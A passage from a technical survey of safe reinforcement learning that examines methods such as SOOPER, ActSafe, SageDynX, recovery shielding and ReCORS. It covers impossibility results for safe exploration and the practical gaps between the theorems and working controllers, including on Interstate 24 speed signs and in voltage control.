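
$$\max_{f}\,J_c(\pi', f) + D(\pi,\pi') \le \xi.$$

The maximum covers all plausible models, and $D$ is an upper bound on the extra cost that the difference in actions could cause. This bound is extremely cautious. For example, $D$ reaches 1 when the two policies' actions differ by only 0.00001, if runs last 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the noise level is 0.1, and the dynamics and cost change by at most one unit per unit of action.

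### SOOPER: a backup policy and a running account of cost

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, which lets the learned policy act as long as a cautious backup policy $\hat\pi$, for example one trained in a simulator, could still take over and finish within budget. The learned policy therefore does not need to be safe by itself.

To decide this, SOOPER needs a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy will cost. The ideal estimate is the highest expected cost under any plausible model:

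$$\bar V_c(s) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi, f}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Searching the whole set $\mathcal{F}_n$ of plausible models is intractable. SOOPER therefore simulates only the average model and adds a surcharge wherever that model is uncertain:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi,\,\mu_n}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\bigl(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\bigr)\right].$$

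The simulation takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the backup policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the true worst case if $\lambda$ is large enough.

During each run SOOPER also keeps count of the cost already incurred. It executes the learned policy's action only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < \xi,$$

and otherwise hands control to the backup policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. Leaving discounting aside, the average model predicts a further cost of 3 if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. With a surcharge of 4 the total is 11, so the backup policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the surcharge to 2, the total is 9 and the same action passes.

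The proof resembles the induction for safety filters, because each accepted action leaves the backup policy able to finish within budget. The rule as stated repeats the test at every step, which would allow the learned policy to regain control. The proof, however, covers only implementations in which the backup policy, once it has taken over, stays in control until the run ends.

The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every run of the learning process. It rests on four numbered assumptions:

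1. **Noise.** The random disturbances are Gaussian, independent and equally strong at every step.
2. **Continuity.** The dynamics, reward and cost cannot change faster than known rates as the state or action changes.
3. **Regularity.** The dynamics belong to the class of functions that the kernel defines, and their complexity is below a known limit $B$.
4. **A safe start.** The backup policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the outset.

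The theorem also requires the model to be calibrated in every round. This follows from the assumptions about noise and regularity if the model is a Gaussian process, but is a further assumption for any other kind of model.

SOOPER's guarantee concerns expected cost, so it does not ensure that a hard constraint is met. As with any cost budget, collisions can still add up over many runs, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. A budget of zero would not solve this, because the rule requires the total to be strictly below the budget and costs are never negative. The backup policy would therefore run all the time. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work. Unlike ordinary cost-budget training, however, SOOPER applies its limit from the first run and not only to the finished policy.

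### How SOOPER learns to need its backup less

Wendl and colleagues train the new policy inside the learned model, where collisions do no harm. Whenever the switching rule would call the backup policy, the simulated run ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the backup policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore benefits from handing over control only if it cannot do better safely. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so no multiplier has to converge. On a cart-pole and a simulated race car, a version that did not end runs this way continued to incur high costs.

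The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which replaces ActSafe's separate exploration stage. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with this bonus, regret grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$. Regret is the total reward lost over $N$ runs compared with the best safe policy, and $\Gamma$ is again how much the data could reveal. The average loss per run is therefore guaranteed to fall to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. Very smooth dynamics satisfy this condition, but rougher ones may not.

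Wendl and colleagues deliberately trained the backup policy under the wrong dynamics. They changed the length of the cart-pole's pole, for instance, and left the forces between tyre and ground out of the race car's model. SOOPER then learned under the correct dynamics on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each, and stayed within budget throughout training on all five. No other method that stayed within budget earned clearly more reward. SOOPER also met the constraint with uniform noise of up to 0.25 added to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the theorem does not cover such noise.

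Wendl and colleagues also ran SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the constraint held throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the backup policy from the simulator. In a second experiment, they trained the backup policy on 25,000 recorded transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without violating the constraint.

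These results give little information about individual runs. In the simulations, each reported cost is an average, usually over 128 runs, so a few runs could have exceeded the limit even if the average did not. For the race car, the cost of touching a tyre is the car's kinetic energy, so a slow brush counts little towards the limit.

A good backup policy accounts for much of the learning speed. In one Safety Gym task, Wendl and colleagues made the goal harder to find by halving its radius. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal as its backup. An older method, SAILR, started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup. It stayed safe but learned more slowly. Two versions that learned the task policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 runs. One of them had the same backup policy as SOOPER but used it only to take over in unsafe situations.

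### Limits on every state

Learned models can also support limits on individual states. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* describes SageDynX, which plans a path that is safe under all plausible models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) uses error intervals to decide when a simple controller should take over. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use a method called ReCORS to calculate a safety probability for a trained policy. All the guarantees in the table hold only with some probability.

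| Method | Main requirements | What the guarantee limits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A safe backup policy; known smoothness limits | Expected cost of a run | From the first run |
| ActSafe | At least one safe policy; known smoothness limits | Expected cost of a run | From the first run |
| SageDynX | A safe set; known smoothness limits; bounded noise | Every state visited | During one continuous run |
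| Recovery shielding | A linear backup controller and its invariant set | Every state visited | Once the model is calibrated |
| ReCORS | Many recorded runs | Every state for $K$ steps | For the trained policy only |

SageDynX comes closest to enforcing a hard constraint during learning. At each planning step, it looks for a path that satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every plausible model. At least one of those models must also predict that the path reaches an informative state. The agent then learns about the dynamics either by collecting the intended data, if the real system follows that prediction, or from the deviation, if it doesn't. SOOPER and ActSafe have to return the machine to a starting position after every run, but SageDynX never has to, which matters for a drone in flight.

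The stricter constraint, a guarantee for every state, requires a known limit on the disturbance. SOOPER's theory permits Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, so an unlucky gust could exceed any fixed safety margin. That is acceptable only because SOOPER constrains an expected cost. SageDynX also cannot discover safe behaviour that is disconnected from behaviour already known to be safe. For example, if a drone could pass through a gap slowly or very fast but would crash at speeds in between, it might never find the fast way by gradual steps.

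Goodall's shield works like a predictive filter with a learned model. Before each step, it predicts the effect of the proposed action followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup controller, and it surrounds each predicted state with an uncertainty region. It accepts the action if all these regions are within the constraints and the last one is inside the control invariant set. The permitted failure probabilities of the steps add up, so with 0.0001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent if the model is calibrated.

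At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 in all ten test environments, averaged over five runs. But it committed safety violations early in training, before the model was properly calibrated, when an agent on a real machine would most need protection. Caution also sometimes reduced the reward. On a cart-pole task that rewarded movement at a set speed, the shielded agent earned 31, while CPO earned 152 with a safety probability of 0.98.

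The method also requires more prior knowledge than one would expect from the phrase "unknown dynamics". Somebody has to provide the backup controller and its invariant set, and calculating these normally requires a model. For a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, Goodall derived the controller from the simulator's dynamics. The shield then intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing to the full 1,000 points the robot earned for staying upright.

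Ma and colleagues make no assumptions about smoothness. They use conformal prediction, which measures how far a model's predictions were off in recorded runs and sets error intervals wide enough to cover a chosen share of new ones. A program then checks whether the resulting regions stay clear of unsafe states for $K$ steps. If $|V|$ of $N$ fresh starting states pass, the probability that a run is safe is at least

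$$\left(\frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of runs that the intervals may miss. Ma and colleagues used $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With these values the result cannot exceed 0.83, even if every starting state passes. Smaller error levels would raise this ceiling but widen the intervals.

On the cart-pole, the guarantee for the ReCORS policy covered at least 50 steps, while none of the compared methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. On the drone tasks, two competitors did equally well, but only because their drones had learned to hover almost in place. Training has no protection, since ReCORS collects its first data with random actions. Each change to the policy also requires a new calibration.

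### From the theorems to working programs

These proofs assume that the smoothness limits are known, and all the model's predictions about untested states depend on them. Suppose the vehicle tests its brakes at two points 10 metres apart, with perfect measurements. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel has to assume a length scale, roughly the distance over which the grip of the road changes. With a length scale of 20 metres, its standard deviation halfway between the points drops to 4 per cent of the starting value. With the same measurements and a length scale of 2 metres, it stays at 99.8 per cent. If there is a patch of ice between the two points, the first model will predict the wrong grip there with low uncertainty.

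In practice, people usually estimate the length scale by maximising the likelihood of the recorded data, as Goodall does. These data come only from places the agent has already visited, which may all be dry road. The proofs assume that the kernel and the limit $B$ are correct, so they do not cover errors in this estimate.

Other quantities in the theorems are too conservative for practical use. SOOPER's proof requires a surcharge factor of

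$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of a single step. For $\bar C = 1$, a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, $\beta = 3$ and a noise level of 0.1, this comes to about 8,900. An uncertainty of just 0.001 in every step would then add about 890 to the predicted cost of a run, although the real discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The backup policy would hardly ever hand over control. Wendl and colleagues instead tested several values of $\lambda$ on the cart-pole. Higher values kept the cost within budget more reliably, and lower values earned more reward. This is a sensible way to tune a program, but a value that works in tests does not carry the proof with it.

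ActSafe has a similar gap, because its theory calls for an optimisation over all plausible models. Vignola and colleagues, whose group includes both Wendl and As, write that such methods replace this intractable problem with heuristics and thereby lose the original guarantee. Their own method draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to be safe under each of them. With enough draws, at least one model is close to the real system with high probability. The number that suffices is

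$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\bigl(1 - e^{-m(B^2/2 + \phi)}\bigr)},$$

where $\phi$ increases as the required closeness becomes stricter. For four state variables, $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1.5 billion models. For twelve state variables it is more than $10^{26}$. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models were enough in practice. This closes the gap for a program that draws as many models as the formula requires, which nobody could do for a drone.

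Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, because the exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. The race car's 25,000 transitions would need a matrix with 625 million entries. Goodall therefore uses an approximation that summarises the data with a smaller set of points. Wendl and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that learn to predict the next state, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty $\sigma_n$.

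Ensembles can handle a simulated humanoid or camera images, but no theorem shows that their intervals contain the true dynamics. Networks with the same design and training data can make similar wrong predictions about a state missing from that data. Recalibration can widen the intervals until they cover the right share of held-out measurements, but, as with conformance checking, that coverage is little evidence about states the agent has yet to visit. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in their experiments, which is evidence for those tasks and the regions the agents explored.

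## How much must be known before learning can be safe

SOOPER starts with a safe backup policy, and other methods that learn the dynamics start with a safe set or with known limits on how fast the dynamics can change. Anytime methods need a first policy that is already within budget. No algorithm can make an agent strictly safe if the agent knows nothing about its system. A short argument proves this, and several theoretical papers have since worked out which kinds of knowledge are enough.

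### Two unmarked pedals

Suppose the vehicle is 10 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s². It is at the edge of its control invariant set, so only full braking from this moment on can prevent a crash. The vehicle has two pedals, and the agent does not know which one is the brake.

Suppose an agent has two pedals, and nothing it has observed shows which is the brake. Pressing the brake is safe, but pressing the other pedal or neither causes a crash, so no first action is safe whichever pedal is the brake. An agent that chooses at random, pressing left with probability $p$, avoids the crash with probability $p$ if the brake is on the left and at most $1-p$ if it is on the right. It therefore cannot guarantee more than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding the crash.

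With a little more room, the agent can safely test a pedal by pressing it briefly and checking whether the vehicle slows down. If the pedal is the accelerator, which adds at most 2 m/s each second, a 0.1-second press takes the vehicle 1.01 metres closer to the wall and raises its speed to 10.2 m/s. The vehicle then needs 10.4 metres to stop, so the test is safe from 11.4 metres away. A half-second test requires 17.4 metres. Shorter tests bring the required distance closer to the original 10 metres.

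The agent still relies on facts it did not learn by driving: that one of the pedals is a brake, how strong the brake is, and how much harm the wrong pedal can do in a tenth of a second.

### An unknown drift and a single observation

The same problem arises when the agent knows exactly what its actions do but not how the system moves by itself. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study systems of the form

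$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state $x$. The drift $f$ is the part of the motion that does not depend on the action $u$, and $g$ describes the effect of the action. The safe set contains the states where a known barrier function $\varphi(x)$ is at least zero.

The impossibility theorem shows that no policy can ensure zero violations if the agent knows $g$ and the present state but has no information about $f$ and no record of the past. The theorem also assumes that the gradient $\nabla\varphi$ is nonzero at some point on the boundary of the safe set.

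The proof starts the system at that boundary point, $x_0$, and lets the policy choose any action $u_0$. One drift that the agent cannot rule out is

$$f(x_0) = -\nabla\varphi(x_0) - g(x_0)\,u_0.$$

With this drift, the barrier function changes at the rate

$$\dot\varphi = \nabla\varphi(x_0)^\top\bigl[f(x_0) + g(x_0)u_0\bigr] = -\lVert\nabla\varphi(x_0)\rVert^2 < 0,$$

so the system leaves the safe set immediately.

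A boat at the edge of a weir is a simple example. The boat's position is the only state variable, the motor sets its speed through the water, and the current is the drift. A single position measurement gives no information about the current. Whatever speed the agent chooses, a slightly faster current would carry the boat over the edge. Choosing the speed at random helps even less than with the pedals, because a strong enough current would carry the boat over at almost every speed the agent might draw.

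A second measurement changes this. Suppose the boat has just moved towards the weir at 3 m/s while the motor was pushing it away at 1 m/s. The current must be 4 m/s, so the motor has to push at more than 4 m/s. Ray and colleagues generalise this step. The velocity just before the agent changes its action is

$$\dot x^- = f(x) + g(x)\,u_{\text{last}}.$$

The state cannot jump, so $f(x)$ is the same just before and just after the change. The new velocity is therefore

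$$\dot x^+ = \dot x^- + g(x)\,(u - u_{\text{last}}),$$

which no longer contains the unknown drift. Ray and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. While $\varphi(x)$ is above a chosen threshold $\theta > 0$, the policy acts freely.
2. At or below the threshold, the program calculates the present velocity from the latest change in the state.
3. It adjusts the previous action so that $\varphi$ rises at a rate of at least $\eta$.
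4. It executes the adjusted action and stores it for the next correction.

A system that starts with $\varphi \ge \theta$ never falls below the threshold, and one that starts below it reaches it within $(\theta - \varphi(x_0))/\eta$ units of time. The algorithm needs some recent history, but this can be arbitrarily short, and the number of measurements does not grow with the number of state variables.

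In one test, the system $\dot x = 1.5x + u$ started at 0.1999, just inside its safe range of −0.2 to 0.2. The policy's own action, $u = -x$, was too weak and would have let the system leave that range after about a millisecond. The algorithm kept it inside from the start, whereas five competing adaptive methods needed to collect data before they could act safely.

### What the short history does not replace

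This theorem does not require the agent to know anything about the drift, but the agent must know in which directions its actions push the system and how strongly, to within known factors. Ray and colleagues give the example of a bicycle, which turns left when the rider steers left. This knowledge rules out the case of the swapped pedals.

The factors may span a wide range, but the corrections then become large. In one simulation, the strength could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. If the boat's motor were equally uncertain, the agent would have to request a change of 15 m/s to be sure of getting at least 3 m/s, and it might get 75 m/s. The theorem permits this because it sets no limit on the actuators. A 4 m/s current would carry a real boat with a top speed of 3 m/s over the weir, even if the agent knew the current exactly.

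The proof also requires at least as many independent actions as state variables. The boat meets this condition, with one of each, but the vehicle facing the wall fails it, with two state variables (distance and speed) and only one action (acceleration). Ray and colleagues' bicycle example also fails, since a single steering angle has to control two variables.

Someone must also supply the barrier function. Almost any smooth description of the safe region will do if the actuators are unlimited, because the system can reverse at the last moment. If braking is limited, the function must account for the stopping distance, as $2bd - v^2$ does, and so must include the braking deceleration $b$. The analysis also assumes continuous time and no noise, and Ray and colleagues leave discrete time steps and random disturbances to future work. Noise matters because dividing the difference between two noisy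 positions by a very short interval gives a very inaccurate velocity.

They also combined the algorithm with REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts a policy's parameters to raise reward, to teach a simulated vehicle to turn right. They report no violations during training, while CPO had some. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the vehicle has four state variables and one steering angle, and the program limited the steering commands. The published settings are also inconsistent. At the stated starting point, where every state variable is zero, the printed barrier function is about −98,500, which would put the vehicle far outside the safe set before it moved. This may be a misprint, but it makes the result hard to check.

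### Knowing a safe policy, or only that one exists

In a CMDP, the most important thing to know is a policy that is already safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares two starting points for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. In both cases, a strictly safe policy exists, meaning its expected cost $c_0$ is below the budget $\xi$, and the agent knows $c_0$. In the first case, it also knows the policy itself.

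An agent that knows the policy can keep every policy it runs within budget, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ for the whole learning process. Liu and colleagues achieve this by estimating costs pessimistically. For each state and action, their algorithm takes the average cost observed so far and adds

$$(1 + H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{16\,|S|^2|A|HK}{\delta},$$

where $N$ counts the earlier visits at the same step of a run, $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $K$ is the number of runs, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The agent runs the known policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $\xi$. From then on, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within budget and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

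The first phase can be extremely long. One example is a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per run, a budget of 1, a known policy with an expected cost of 0.5, $\delta = 0.05$ and a billion planned runs. Even if the known policy passes through the same states every time, the agent has to repeat it about 560 million times before it may try anything else. Halving the gap between $c_0$ and $\xi$ makes this phase about four times longer. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it is little help in estimating how long a practical program would need.

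An agent that knows only that a strictly safe policy exists has to look for it. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier and a temporary safety margin that shrinks as learning proceeds. It guarantees, again with high probability, that

$$\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - \xi\bigr)\right]_+$$

stays below a fixed limit however many runs follow. Here $\pi_k$ is the policy in run $k$, and the plus sign replaces a negative total with zero. Earlier algorithms with comparable reward guarantees allowed this total to grow with the square root of the number of runs. In the small example above, however, the fixed limit comes to roughly 25 billion if one leaves out constant factors.

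"Zero violation" here refers to expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the budget. The bounded version is even weaker, because cautious policies offset dangerous ones. With a budget of 1, policies whose expected costs alternate between 0 and 2 have a total violation of zero, although half of them exceed the budget.

### Violations that cannot cancel out

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, remove this loophole. They constrain the cost at every step and count only the excess,

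$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\bigl(0,\ g_h(s_h^k, a_h^k)\bigr),$$

where $g_h$ is the cost at step $h$, and a positive value means that the action was unsafe. A safe step can no longer compensate for an unsafe one.

If the agent knows no safe actions at the start, some violation is unavoidable. Wei and colleagues give a lower bound on the total violation that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{HK}$, so in the worst case, four times as many runs lead to at least about twice the total violation. The total has no fixed limit, even though the average per run falls towards zero. Liu and colleagues' bounded total is compatible with this because it lets safe runs cancel out violations in others.

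The algorithm that Wei and colleagues propose matches this growth in $K$. It explores risky actions early, which is odd for a safety method. It estimates costs optimistically, so it treats an untested action as safe until the data show otherwise, and it raises the penalty on unsafe actions from run to run. If the agent must discover the unsafe actions by trying them, it should do so quickly and avoid them for the rest of training. This may be acceptable if a violation means a late delivery, but not for the vehicle, which must avoid even one collision while learning where the wall is.

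Wei and colleagues also describe what earlier methods needed to remain safe with high probability throughout learning. One required a known safe action in every state. Another required a known network of safe transitions between states and limits on how quickly rewards and transitions can change. Their own method needs neither, but it assumes that every state has at least one safe action, even if the agent does not know which. It also assumes that the costs are regular enough for the agent to learn them from samples.

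### How narrow the initial uncertainty must be

A known safe policy is only one form of initial information. An engineer may instead know the dynamics to within certain limits, and for a simple system it is possible to calculate how narrow these limits have to be. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, consider one position $x$ and one action $u$, with

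$$x_{t+1} = a^* x_t + b^* u_t + w_t,$$

where $a^*$ and $b^*$ are unknown constants and $w_t$ is random noise. The agent tries to stay near zero without using large actions. One application they mention is keeping a room at a fixed temperature, where $x$ would be the deviation from the target. The expected next position, $a^*x_t + b^*u_t$, must stay between a lower and an upper limit.

Schiffer and Janson write that, without prior knowledge, no first action is safe for all possible values of $a^*$ and $b^*$. In their model, however, the system starts at zero, where doing nothing is safe whatever the constants are, so strictly the problem begins one step later. Once noise has moved the system away from zero, a large enough $a^*$ can carry it past a limit whatever the agent does.

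They therefore assume that the agent has a safe initial controller, and for noise of at most $\bar w$ they show how to obtain one from limits on the constants. Suppose $a^*$ lies between $\underline a$ and $\bar a$, and $b^*$ between $\underline b$ and $\bar b$, all positive. The engineer picks any pair $(a,b)$ within these limits and uses the action $u = -(a/b)x$, which would cancel the system's movement exactly if the guess were right. The expected next position is then

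$$a^*x - b^*\frac{a}{b}x = x\left[(a^*-a) - \frac{a}{b}(b^*-b)\right],$$

so it can be no farther from zero than $|x|(1+\bar a/\underline b)$ times the width of the wider interval. If the position limits are $\pm D$ and the run lasts $T$ steps, the controller is safe enough to start learning as long as

$$\text{width} \le \frac{D - \bar b/\ln T}{(1+\bar a/\underline b)(D+\bar w)}.$$

The term $\bar b/\ln T$ leaves room for the small test actions from which the agent learns.

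For the room, suppose the permitted deviation $D$ is 2 degrees, the noise is also at most 2 degrees, and the run lasts a million steps. An engineer then knows enough to begin learning safely if they know that $a^*$ lies between 0.77 and 1 and $b^*$ between 1 and 1.23. If the permitted deviation is only 1 degree, the intervals can be no wider than about 0.15. Tighter safety limits therefore require more precise knowledge before learning begins, and so does stronger noise.

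This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A more careful controller might work with wider intervals, and Schiffer and Janson write that, to their knowledge, nobody has determined the exact minimum. They show that the initial controller need not be safe for the whole run. For a run of a million steps, one of their algorithms needs a controller that stays safe for about 1,000 steps while small random changes are added to its actions. The other, which works with more types of noise, needs about 10,000 such steps. After that, the agent can rely on its own estimates of $a^*$ and $b^*$.

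Safety constraints can speed up learning. If the noise is strong enough to push the system across much of the safe range, the agent often has to make abrupt corrections, and it can learn the dynamics from their effects without extra experiments. The guarantee is probabilistic, but the chance of a violation falls faster than $1/T$ as the run length $T$ grows. The main results, like the theorem by Ray and colleagues, set no limit on the strength of the actions. Schiffer and Janson expect that they can add one, but the initial controller would then have to respect it too.

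### What black-box methods still know

These results make it easier to judge methods that claim to need no model. In the implicit safe set algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, a simulator and a design rule replace the equations of motion. The rule contains much of the missing knowledge. It concerns the coefficients of a safety index,

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle, $\dot d$ is its rate of change, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest permitted distance. Positive values are unsafe here, the opposite of the convention for barrier functions. In its continuous-time form, the rule is

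$$\frac{n\,(\sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} + k v_{\max})^{(n-1)/n}}{k} \le \frac{-a_{\min}}{v_{\max}},$$

with $v_{\max}$ the highest speed and $-a_{\min}$ the strongest deceleration.

For the vehicle, $-a_{\min}$ is $b$. With $n = 1$ the rule reduces to $k \ge v_{\max}/b$, so a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s² require $k$ to be at least 2 seconds. Leaving aside $\sigma$ and $d_{\min}$, the vehicle then has to keep 20 metres free at 10 m/s, although it could stop in 10. The engineer doesn't have to write down the dynamics but still needs to know $b$, on which the braking example depends. The limits on speed and acceleration are also relative to the obstacle, so with people nearby they depend on how fast the people can move and change speed.

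While the robot runs, the algorithm searches for a safe action by starting from the one the policy proposes and moving in several random directions, doubling its step until the simulator predicts a safe result. It then keeps halving the remaining interval to find the edge of the safe actions. If this fails, it tries a grid of actions and refines the grid until one of them is safe. Zhao and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many steps, but a machine that must act every few milliseconds may not have time to finish them. With 10 values per actuator, the grid has 100 points for a robot with two actuators and 10 million for an arm with seven.

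These trials must run in a simulator, because the filter could not undo an unsafe action on the real machine. Zhao and colleagues argue that suitable simulators, including neural networks trained on recorded data, are usually available. With such a network, the proof shows that the robot is safe in the network's predictions. The continuous-time proof also assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at any moment, so it does not cover a robot between two people approaching from opposite sides.

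Sampling-based policy gradients leave out a different part of the problem. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describe a model-free method that draws only safe actions. In each state $x$, these form the set

$$C(x) = \{u : \mathcal T(x,u) \in \mathcal S\},$$

where $\mathcal T$ gives the next state and $\mathcal S$ is the safe set. The program draws actions from the policy until one falls into $C(x)$, which amounts to masking for continuous actions. If the policy gives the safe actions a total probability of 1 per cent, this takes 100 draws on average.

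Unlike with projection, the usual convergence proofs for policy gradients still apply, because the agent learns with the same restricted policy that it executes. But Suttle and colleagues assume that $C(x)$ is known in every state and leave learning it to future work. Because the definition of $C(x)$ contains the dynamics $\mathcal T$, the safety guarantee requires either a model or another test that identifies safe actions, such as a control barrier function, even though the policy update is model-free.

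They also require $C(x)$ to have at least a certain volume everywhere. At the edge of the vehicle's control invariant set, only one action is safe, and the chance of drawing exactly that action from a continuous distribution is zero. The engineer could avoid this by planning as if the brakes were weaker than they are, which would make the vehicle somewhat more cautious. The convergence proof for deterministic systems also requires the states reachable in one step to fill a region with positive volume. The vehicle does not meet this condition, because a single acceleration leads only to a line of possible distances and speeds. This affects the convergence proof, not the safety of the actions.

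A third group of methods learns the barrier function with a neural network. Bouvier (2024) explains in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that such a certificate is valid only in states where it has been checked, a weakness shared by neural approximations of reachability. His method, POLICEd RL, enforces a hard constraint on the learned policy without needing the environment's equations. It requires a deterministic environment and an affine constraint, meaning one with a flat boundary.

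Testing finitely many states can be enough to verify a certificate if there is a known limit on how quickly the checked quantity changes between states. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every state is within $\varepsilon$ of a tested one. If all the tested states satisfy the condition with a margin of at least $L\varepsilon$, then every state satisfies it. But the condition usually also depends on the next state, so calculating $L$ requires a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change between states. Data from the tested states cannot provide that limit, just as two brake tests cannot rule out a patch of ice between them.

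## What ties a method to one application

Safety proofs depend on elements such as a barrier function, a backup policy or a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change, and each of these is specific to one system. Engineers who move a method to another machine can usually keep the learning algorithm, but they have to rebuild much of what the safety proof depends on.

### The parts that need rebuilding

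Someone has to decide which states are unsafe. Gu and colleagues note that even in standard benchmarks, designers tailor the cost functions to specific tasks. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method for reducing falls while simulated robots learn, relies on a safe region its designers defined by hand.

The engineer derives the safety function from this definition and a dynamics model. The backup policy is just as specific to the machine, since full braking suits the vehicle in front of the wall but not a drone in the air. The recovery controller in *SafeExplorer* can also fail, so a custom-built backup may not have a proof.

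A method can also depend on the form of the actions. Masking is easiest with a short list of actions, so an engineer may replace a continuous steering angle with a few fixed values, which can worsen performance. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study in which agents using masking with only three actions reached the goal less reliably than agents using projection with continuous actions, and they suspect that the coarse choice of actions was the reason.

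Someone also has to tune penalties, margins and thresholds. *SEVI* (2026) trained a robot directly on hardware to insert a USB plug, in three separate three-hour sessions. The robot had 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than with SQRL, an earlier method that learns to predict danger. This single task required demonstrations, a recovery policy, settings for the safety predictor and gating thresholds, which the researchers kept the same in all three sessions. The repetition makes a lucky result less likely, but a different task would need new demonstrations and probably a new recovery policy.

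### Road signs, voltages and a robot arm

On 8 March 2024, learned policies began setting speed limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Every 30 seconds, an agent at each sign chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 10 million decisions and 8 million trips by the end of April.

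A national manual allows the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when the signs warn of a slowdown. So if the next sign downstream shows 30, a mask removes 50, 60 and 70 from the agent's choices. Other guards keep the limits close to the actual traffic speed, apply the legal maximum for each stretch and remove isolated peaks, such as the 60 in 30, 60, 50.

None of these checks requires a traffic prediction, because the rules concern only the numbers on the signs and the speeds that sensors currently measure. The filter can therefore enforce the rules without a dynamics model, but it does not guarantee that vehicles will not collide. A term in the reward encourages the agents to slow traffic before it reaches a queue, but does not require them to. Zhang and colleagues report that the guards left the policy's choice unchanged up to 98 per cent of the time. Even at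 that rate, the guards override 200,000 of every 10 million decisions, so they are a routine part of the controller.

In an electricity distribution network, the agent adjusts devices that supply or absorb reactive power to raise or lower the voltage nearby. *Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (2024) trained agents on test networks of 33 and 69 nodes to reduce power losses while keeping voltages within limits. The method did not need accurate network parameters and came close to the theoretical optimum, but it is a cost-budget method without a filter.

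*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) combines Lagrangian training with corrections to unsafe actions. The corrections use the network's sensitivities, which describe how strongly each voltage responds to each device. If a voltage is at 1.06 times its nominal value, the limit is 1.05, and absorbing one megavar of reactive power lowers the voltage by 0.02, the correction is half a megavar. In another network, the same device might lower the voltage by only 0.005 per megavar, so the correction would be two megavars.

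The third system, by Thumm and colleagues, is a robot arm with a filter that accepts a movement only if the arm could still stop before a person reaches it.

| Part | Speed limits on I-24 | Voltage control | Robot arm near people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcome | Signs that break a highway rule | A voltage outside its limits | Contact while the arm is moving |
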